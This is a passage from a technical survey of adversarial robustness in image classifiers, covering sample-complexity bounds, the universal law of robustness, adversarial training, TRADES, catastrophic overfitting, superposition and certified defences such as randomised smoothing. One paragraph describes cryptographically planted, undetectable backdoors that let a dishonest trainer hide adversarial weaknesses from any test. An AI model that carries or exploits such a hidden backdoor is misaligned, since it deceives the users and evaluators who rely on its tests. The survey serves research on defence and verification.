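Other theorists ask how many examples are enough whatever the distribution, which is the question of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For ordinary learning, the number needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension v of the class of classifiers under consideration. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d values, v is about d.

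The natural method for robust learning is an idealised form of adversarial training, which chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this method can fail however many examples it gets. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of only 1, and a set of allowed changes, for which it fails, as does every other method that must choose a classifier from the class. They also found a method that can choose a classifier from outside the class and can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension. However, Montasser (2026) recounts in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that the best guarantee for this method required a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

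Hanneke and Shaeiri closed that gap in September 2026 in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They proved that, for every class and every set of allowed changes, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, reaching a robust error of e takes a number of examples proportional to v/e. If it doesn't, getting within e of the lowest robust error in the class takes a number proportional to v/e². Montasser had independently proved the v/e result slightly earlier, by a different argument.

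Their method trains a robust classifier on every possible subset of the training examples and gives each classifier one vote. Any one of these classifiers may have a mistake within an attacker's reach of almost every new input, so relying on just one fails. But the classifiers make mistakes in different places, so to fool the vote, an attacker has to find one altered input that about half of them get wrong.

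The proof shows that such inputs are rare. If an attacker can alter a training example so that a vote among the classifiers trained without it is wrong, then at least half of those classifiers are wrong on the altered input. Every classifier trained with the example gets the altered input right, because robust training covered that change. So a mistake on the altered input means that the example was missing from training. If many examples could be altered this way, the pattern of mistakes would show a great deal about which ones were missing, and a class with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns for that. Counting the patterns gives a limit of 60v such examples, however large the training set. With v = 10 and 60,000 training examples, at most 1% can be altered this way.

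This is consistent with the result on Gaussian clouds. Linear classifiers on 3,072 values have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so both ordinary and robust learning need thousands of examples on the hardest distributions. Classifying the clouds is far easier. Ordinary learning needs one example, and robust learning needs about √3072, or 55, ignoring constants. Robustness can therefore multiply the data needed for an easy task without increasing the data needed in the worst case, a distinction Hanneke and Shaeiri also make.

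The 2026 result therefore shows that robustness doesn't always require more data, but it leaves open whether it does for photographs. It guarantees robustness only relative to the most robust classifier in the hypothesis class, which may not be very robust. Networks with millions of parameters generally have VC dimensions larger than their training sets, so the bound gives no useful number for them. The result also assumes exact robust training on each subset, which adversarial training only approximates.

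Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks can cause extra error that no amount of data removes. They assume that the probability of each label varies smoothly across the inputs and that both labels are about equally likely for some inputs. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the best possible classifier's error on unaltered inputs. In the worst case, the difference is on the order of the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The second depends on how far the attacker can change an input, and it remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly.

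The second term comes from places where the more likely label switches. A classifier can switch its answer there too, which exposes every input within ε of the switch to attack, or it can ignore a brief switch and accept some clean errors. The best classifier makes whichever choice adds less error at each place.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had already found the same two-term form for predicting numbers. In both settings, attacks below a threshold size don't change the order of the error. In one of the simplest classification cases, with one-dimensional inputs, the threshold falls as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 for a thousand examples and 0.0001 for a million. As the data grows, an attack of fixed size accounts for a larger share of the error, because less of the error comes from having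 limited data.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also worked out how robust a classifier can be if it must keep the best possible clean accuracy. In the same one-dimensional case, with a budget that shrinks as n^(−1/2), this classifier's excess robust error is of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−3/8) for a classifier that can give up some clean accuracy. The trade-off exists but is small, since the ratio of the two rates is n^(1/24), or about 1.8 at a million examples.

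Photographs badly violate the theory's assumptions. The theory requires the data to have some minimum density everywhere in the cube of possible inputs, and Pal and colleagues deny that natural images do. In 3,072 dimensions, with a typical choice of smoothness, the statistical term falls by only 0.7% as the number of examples grows from one to 50,000. Actual image classifiers learn much faster, so photographs must have structure that these worst-case rates don't account for. The paper's one test on natural data used three measurements per breast-cancer case and compared training methods, but didn't test whether the cost was unavoidable.

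### Larger models

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model can't fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters learns from n examples of d values each, and fits the training labels more closely than the random noise in them would allow an honest predictor to do. Its Lipschitz constant then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

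The symbol ≳ omits constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the training error is. Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures (n) of 3,072 values each (d), so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 6 million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 5.1. The minimum for one with 316 million parameters is 0.7.

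The proof works by counting functions. On high-dimensional data, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, because of the concentration of measure described in the previous section. If the labels are random, the chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ enough to matter, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this bound gives the law.

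How much a constant of 5.1 limits robustness depends on the scale of the inputs. The law uses units in which a typical input has length about 1. In those units, the input must change by at least 0.2 to move the output of a function with this constant from +1 to 0, where a two-class decision would flip. On the previous section's hypothetical sphere of pictures, which has radius 13.9, that is an ℓ2 change of 2.7, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5. On these figures, the law would rule out robustness at the usual budget only for networks with fewer than about 200,000 parameters, so it would not rule it out for a network with 6 million.

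The proven constants are weaker still. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives them explicitly but doesn't optimize them, and they include a factor of 1/512. For Gaussian data, this brings the guaranteed minimum for the 6-million-parameter network below 0.01. The law describes how the required size grows with n and d, but it isn't a usable specification for any one network.

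The law also has several conditions. The labels must contain noise, because otherwise a smooth function with few parameters might fit them perfectly. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and changes to the input are measured in the ℓ2 norm. Most importantly, the data must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry here means that the values of a smooth function concentrate around their average, as they do on a sphere. When Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped this condition, the factor d disappeared and the bound became √(n/p), which is about 0.09 for the 6-million-parameter network. Peter shows that the examples need not be independent, and that a weaker form of concentration is enough to keep the original rate if the model isn't too large for the number of examples. Some concentration is still necessary for the factor d,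 and nobody has shown that photographs have it.

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't limit how high the constant can go. A network with 316 million parameters could have a constant of 0.7 or 700. Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues about two simplified kinds of network. Random-feature models, which train only the last layer and leave the first layer's weights random, are not robust at any size. Models that treat the network as linear in its weights near their starting values do reach the law's lower bound once p is about nd. Extra parameters make smoothness possible, but whether a network is smooth also depends on its design and training.

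Bubeck and Sellke's own proof that nd parameters are enough illustrates the same point. They store all the training inputs and labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump at each input, with height equal to its label. The resulting function fits the training set robustly, because it matches every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But it outputs zero on new inputs, which in high dimensions are far from all the stored ones, so it does not generalize.

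The law applies only to models that fit their training labels with error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early, before the model starts fitting noise, could therefore avoid the need for a large model. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid that need, because the law also applies to the small network.

They compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, instead of 784, the law suggests a robust model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. That roughly matches the experiments, and is much closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, a collection of about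 14 million photographs, they estimated that robust models would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The largest robustly trained models at the time had at most about a billion.

The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that it was a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in each picture. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They note that the relevant dimension may be higher than 40, because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. But since the parameter estimate can change by a factor of 20 or more, it doesn't show that current models are too small.

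### More computation

Even with enough data to identify a robust classifier, finding it may take too long. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, constructed a classification task with this property. A simple linear classifier is easy to learn and does well on ordinary inputs, but small changes fool it. Another classifier withstands much larger changes, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. An exhaustive search would find it, but would take time exponential in the dimension.

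They proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do better. Algorithms in this broad class use averages over the data, such as the average gradient of the loss, each given with a small error, and never use individual examples. Most standard learning methods, including gradient descent, can run this way. In the constructed task, the robust rule depends on a pattern along one hidden direction, and averages over the data are almost the same whichever direction that is, so an algorithm limited to averages would need exponentially many of them.

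The proof does not rule out success by an algorithm outside this class. The larger doubt is whether robust features are as hard to find in natural data as in the constructed task. The hidden direction in that task works much like a secret key, and there is no known reason for photographs to contain one. Adversarial training makes image classifiers considerably more robust using only gradients, so photographs can't be as hard as the constructed task. Part of the remaining gap could still be computational, but nobody has shown how to determine whether it is.

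Montasser proved a different computational limit, on the number of robust training runs. For some classes, a learner needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, where v is the VC dimension. This is 2,047 runs for a VC dimension of 10 and about 2 million for a VC dimension of 20. With even one run fewer, any learner will have a robust error above 20% on some task at least a third of the time, no matter how many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a vote among three runs is enough. The voting method therefore removes the need for exponentially many examples, but for these classes the number of training runs still grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

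The classes that need so many runs are again constructed for the purpose. The number of runs grows only in proportion to v for linear classifiers, and as a power of v for networks of simple threshold units. These rates are more encouraging, but each run must find the exact minimum of the robust training error, which may itself be intractable.

Checking that a classifier is robust can be as hard as finding a robust one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) used cryptography to construct a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. Testing therefore can't establish robustness in general. The construction requires a dishonest trainer who plants the weakness and keeps the key to it, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything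 similar by accident. But a classifier from an untrusted supplier could score well against every known attack and still have no robustness at all.

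## The view that better training will close the gap

The limits on data, size and computation come from mathematical models that may not describe photographs, so better training might still close the gap. People who hold this view attribute fragility to how networks are trained. Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered pictures but does not penalize wrong answers on slightly altered ones. If that is the cause, training on altered pictures should help.

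### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training attacks each picture before the network learns from it. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, one update goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures, commonly 128.
2. Attack every picture with about ten steps of PGD, moving each value by, for example, 2/255 at each step and clipping it to within 8/255 of the original.
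3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

Ten attack steps take ten gradient computations and the weight update takes one more, so the whole run needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Changing the weights in step 3 also changes which attack is worst, so the step might not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, which shows that for smooth functions the gradient computed at the worst-case input points towards a lower worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the attack has found the true maximum, which ten steps only approximate.

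Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust, but not completely. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarial training of the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, with seven attack steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training gave 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%.

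### A dial between clean and robust accuracy

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, separates the two goals that plain adversarial training mixes together. Its loss for one picture is

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, f gives a probability for each class, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The attack searches for the change that moves the network's answer furthest from its answer on the unaltered picture, whether or not that answer was right. β sets the balance between the two terms.

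Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the right class a probability of 90% on the unaltered picture and 45% after the attack. Network B gives it 55% before the attack and 52% after. With β = 1, A has the lower loss, 0.56 against 0.60. With β = 6, A's loss is 2.83 and B's is 0.61. A high β therefore favours networks whose predictions change little under attack, even if they are less sure of the right answer. With β = 0, the method is ordinary training.

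Other methods have a similar trade-off parameter. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10 with one such method, and raising the parameter lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both. TRADES results also need careful checking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES training with some choices of β, batch size and learning rate hides useful gradients from attacks, so the network looks more robust than it is.

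Adjusting the balance between clean and robust accuracy only selects among the combinations that a given training set allows. To improve both, researchers add data, often by having an image generator produce millions of pictures. Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples suggests why this helps. Robust training makes the network discard patterns that an attacker can easily alter, so it learns less from each picture and needs more of them. Extra pictures are also easy to use in TRADES, because the second term of its loss doesn't need labels.

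A generator trained on the same 50,000 pictures can contain little information about cats beyond what those pictures show. But it can produce plausible cats between and around the real ones, where the network's answers also have to be stable. Pan, Tang and colleagues raised the concern in 2025 that some generated pictures may resemble the test pictures closely enough to inflate the scores.

### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

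Adversarial training fails in two well-known ways. The milder is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. After a certain point in training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. The simplest remedy is to test robustness on held-out pictures during training and keep the most robust version of the network. More training pictures should also help, since a larger set is harder to memorise. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that networks overfit in both ordinary and adversarial training because they memorise particular training patterns too thoroughly.

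The other failure occurs when training uses a faster attack that takes one large step instead of ten small ones, which cuts the gradient computations per weight update from eleven to two. In many runs, this works for a while and then abruptly stops working. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, shows a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training set. The training loss did not reveal the collapse because the network still resisted the one-step attack it was training on.

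Lin had attributed this catastrophic overfitting to attacked pictures on which the one-step attack fails to mislead the classifier. Training on these pictures distorts the boundary between classes, which produces more of them. Lin also found that the network forms shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust.

Pan looked at the weights instead, saving them every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks, which had been closely aligned, became unrelated. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss is nearly flat along that line, it provides almost no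 gradient to move the weights back. The running average kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

This suggested a fix that takes little compute: resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out pictures falls more than eight points below its best. Pan added it to a stronger one-step method that collapsed in two of four runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Multi-step training with averaged weights scored 50.49% and took about twice as long.

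The evidence for the reset is thin. Only one of the four runs triggered it, and Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The timing also matters a lot. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the run that needed the reset ended at 7.94%.

The account is better at explaining why training fails to recover than why the weights drift. Pan attributes the drift to random noise in the updates, but also says that the drift has a persistent direction in plain one-step training, which noise alone would not produce. Pan measured the flat path in this same kind of training, where the reset doesn't work.

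### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The best evidence that fragility comes from what networks learn is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

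$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A feature is useful but brittle if it predicts the label on ordinary inputs but can fail when the input changes slightly. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether brittle or robust.

To find out whether real pictures contain brittle features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class at random and altered the picture over 100 gradient steps to make the network assign it to that class, keeping the total change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. They then relabelled the picture as the target class. A picture labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog.

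They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures in the ordinary way, then tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

That version had a possible flaw, because the attack might have made the dog very slightly more cat-like in ways a person could see. In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from visible features would call normal cats deer and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on these images still got 43.7% of normal images right. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes.

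| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class, relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards the next class, relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network learned a lot that applied to normal pictures, so the adversarial changes must contain patterns that really go with cats, even though people can't see them. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing that applied to normal pictures. This would also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns. A further result fits this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second version, and the designs that learned most from it were also the ones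 that attacks on the original network fooled most often.

They also ran the reverse experiment, starting from unrelated pictures and adjusting the pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal response matched its response to a given training picture. The resulting pictures kept mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Adversarial training gave much higher robust accuracy, 70.9%, but the same procedure with an ordinary network as the guide gave 0%, so changing only the data had produced some robustness.

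The experiment has held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical research groups ended up replicating and extending it. Among them, Goh measured the leak in the first version and found it small. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern and don't transfer between networks, so brittle features can't be the whole explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to calling brittle features "useful". It argues that a real feature should also help networks that learn in ways other than predicting labels, and that brittle features don't.

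Optimists find the result encouraging because adversarial training can teach a network to ignore brittle features. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, this lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, but it doesn't always have to. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, which robust training finds but ordinary training doesn't.

### Features that share directions

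A rival account puts the weakness inside the network. A layer with 500 units has 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do this by giving them directions that overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. If feature i is active at strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, with length 1, then the network's reading of feature j is

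$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the idea and found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. It left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more superposition meant more vulnerability in networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, and that adversarial training reduced both.

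In a real image network, superposition could only be measured indirectly, by training a second network to break the first one's activity into separate features. The second network did this more accurately for robust networks, which suggests that they had less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the final layer as normal pictures.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the true class is always known. Each class has its own input values, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this information through a layer too narrow to give each class its own direction, so the directions overlap. The attacks PGD found almost exactly matched those predicted from the overlaps. When the layer was wide enough to avoid overlap,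 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of directions, and 5% of the time when the arrangements could differ.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a two-dimensional layer and found that the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional network was not typical, since it classified only 58.7% of normal pictures correctly. Strong weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, compressed a wider network enough to raise the correlation to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but have not shown that it is necessary.

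The two accounts are compatible, and each has a constructed case where it explains the vulnerability without the other. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the data contain brittle features that fool even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer to crowd. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the data contain no brittle features, and crowding alone causes the vulnerability. How much each contributes on photographs remains unknown. The relabelling experiment can't settle this, because Gorton and Lewis explain its result differently. In their account, the adversarial changes activate interfering mixtures of useful features, and a second network can learn from those mixtures too.

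A decisive test would change one suspected cause and hold the other fixed. Suppose researchers reduced superposition in an image network while keeping the pictures and the ordinary training the same. The superposition account predicts that the network would become more robust, while the brittle-features account predicts little change, because the brittle patterns would be as useful as before. Widening the network isn't enough to reduce superposition, because the network might fill the extra room with more features. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, and Stevinson and colleagues directly controlled it only at the point just before the final layer.

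If brittle features cause most of the vulnerability, a network has to give up some real information to become robust. If crowding causes most of it, the network might keep the information but need more room to store it.

### Changes that training did not cover

Even successful adversarial training covers only the kinds of change it uses, which is the hardest objection to the view that better training will close the gap. Robustness under one norm guarantees little under another. A network that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is certain to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual budget of 0.5, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value. Actual networks may withstand more, but the training doesn't ensure it.

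Ilyas and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect that robustness to attacks in one norm will transfer only partly to others. They analysed two classes that form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. An ordinary classifier relies heavily on directions in which the clouds are narrow, because even a small shift there is strong evidence about the class. Robust training against ℓ2 attacks makes the classifier act as if the clouds were wider, especially in the narrow directions. Suppose the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the centres are equally far apart in both. The ordinary classifier gives the narrow direction 100 times the weight of the wide one. By their formula, robust training at a moderate attack strength reduces this to about nine times. This correction is specific to the norm used in training, and a different norm would need a different correction.

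In the broadest test, which Talluri describes, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each against 16 models. In the worst case over these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. The test is severe, since adding attacks can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, and some of the strengths go beyond what the models were trained for. But attackers can choose their method too. Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms.

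Defenders reply that the missing attacks can be added to training. A network can train on whichever of several attacks does the most damage to each picture, though with three ten-step attacks this takes 31 or more gradient computations per update instead of eleven. It can also be trained on new attacks as they appear. Talluri describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that does this while limiting how much the network's outputs shift, which preserves more of its resistance to earlier attacks. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks, but it offers no guarantee against types of attack left out of training.

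## The view that guarantees are attainable for a stated set of changes

Adversarial training gives no guarantee even against the kinds of changes used in training. Some researchers therefore aim for certificates, which prove that no change in a stated set, usually changes up to a given size in one norm, alters the classifier's answer on a given input. A certificate holds against every attack within the set, including those not yet invented.

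Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier can be robust without being certifiable, and certifiable without being robust. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, since a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

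### Checking a trained network

The most direct approach is to check every allowed change to a trained network's input at once. Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Once we fix which units are positive, the network is linear, and a standard optimiser can determine whether any allowed change alters the answer. But 50 units that could be either positive or negative give about 10¹⁵ cases. Solvers can usually skip most of them, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

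Relaxed verification is faster because it checks a larger, simpler set of outputs that is guaranteed to contain all the real ones. If every output in the larger set gives the same answer, the network is robust; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose a network has one input x, which an attacker can move anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. One unit computes x + 1, another computes x + 0.5, and the score is the first minus the second. Both units stay positive, so the score is always 0.5. A simple relaxed verifier bounds each unit separately. The first is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.9, so the verifier can only guarantee a score of at least −0.3. It fails to certify this stable network because its bounds don't account for both units moving together.

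Better relaxations account for some of these connections but take more computation. Another option is to train the network so that the simple bounds work well, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that networks trained with one such method often had many weights at exactly zero.

### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Verification is hard because an ordinary network's output can change very quickly in a few directions, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A network with a known Lipschitz constant L avoids this problem. If its scores are far apart, a small change can't close the gap. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is

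$$R = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises. With L = 1 and the top two scores at 0.9 and 0.4, no change shorter than 0.35 can alter the answer. This certificate requires running the network only once.

Most ordinary image networks have a Lipschitz constant, but *LiST* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. Twenty layers that can each double a change give a bound of about a million, which would shrink the radius in the example to less than a millionth.

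Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the usual choice is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the input without changing its length. Designers can get such matrices in three ways. A penalty in the loss can push the weights towards orthogonality, although they may not quite reach it. A formula can turn any set of trainable numbers into an orthogonal matrix, or the training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

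A large lead for the top score is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also small. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction was enough to remove the lead. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

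A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough either, since a 1-Lipschitz network trained in the ordinary way tends to have leads close to zero. Researchers therefore use losses that reward a lead up to some target size. More data also helps. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

In principle, a network under this constraint can still learn a good smooth classifier. Murari and colleagues proved that one family of 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. But the constraint rules out some popular designs. The standard attention layer, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

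The software must also implement the proof correctly. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found flaws in the code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were common. A more general risk comes from the power method, a standard way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

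### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no special network, because any classifier can serve as the base classifier, which labels the noisy copies for the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certify a picture as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and see which class the base classifier chooses most often.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
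3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the class's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in the ℓ2 norm is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

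The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud by the length of the change. We know only that the base classifier gives the winning class to at least 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the other 1% lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the original cloud's centre. Moving the cloud by 0.5 then lowers the winning share to about 91%, and the vote is tied only when the cloud has moved by 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote alone, because for any longer change there is a base classifier with the same vote for which the answer changes.

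Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz networks because it in effect gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share of the vote gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. The vote has to be estimated only because nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network.

Estimating the share from a finite number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, that class's true share could be slightly below 1. A true share of 0.99993 would produce a unanimous vote about once in a thousand tries, so 0.99993 is the highest lower bound that 99.9% confidence allows. This caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Using a million copies would raise the cap only to about 4.3σ.

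More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to classify. The base classifier must classify noisy pictures well, which an ordinary network doesn't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies.

The radii are small compared with the noise. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level. Picture files store only whole levels, so an attacker limited to this radius could change about 16,000 values by one level each, or a single value by half its range. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves each value by 64 levels, and its ℓ2 length is about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5.

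### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compared the main smoothing methods up to that year, and the table shows the results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet. SmoothAdv added adversarial training, and Boosting combined several base classifiers.

| Method | ImageNet: certified (clean) | CIFAR-10: certified (clean) |
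|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2019 | 16.0% (33.0%) | 2.0% (44.0%) |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49.0% (67.0%) | 43.0% (75.0%) |
| SmoothAdv, 2019, no extra data | 56.0% (65.0%) | 57.6% (75.6%) |
| Boosting, 2022 | 57.0% (65.6%) | 60.4% (76.8%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 65.5% (91.2%) |

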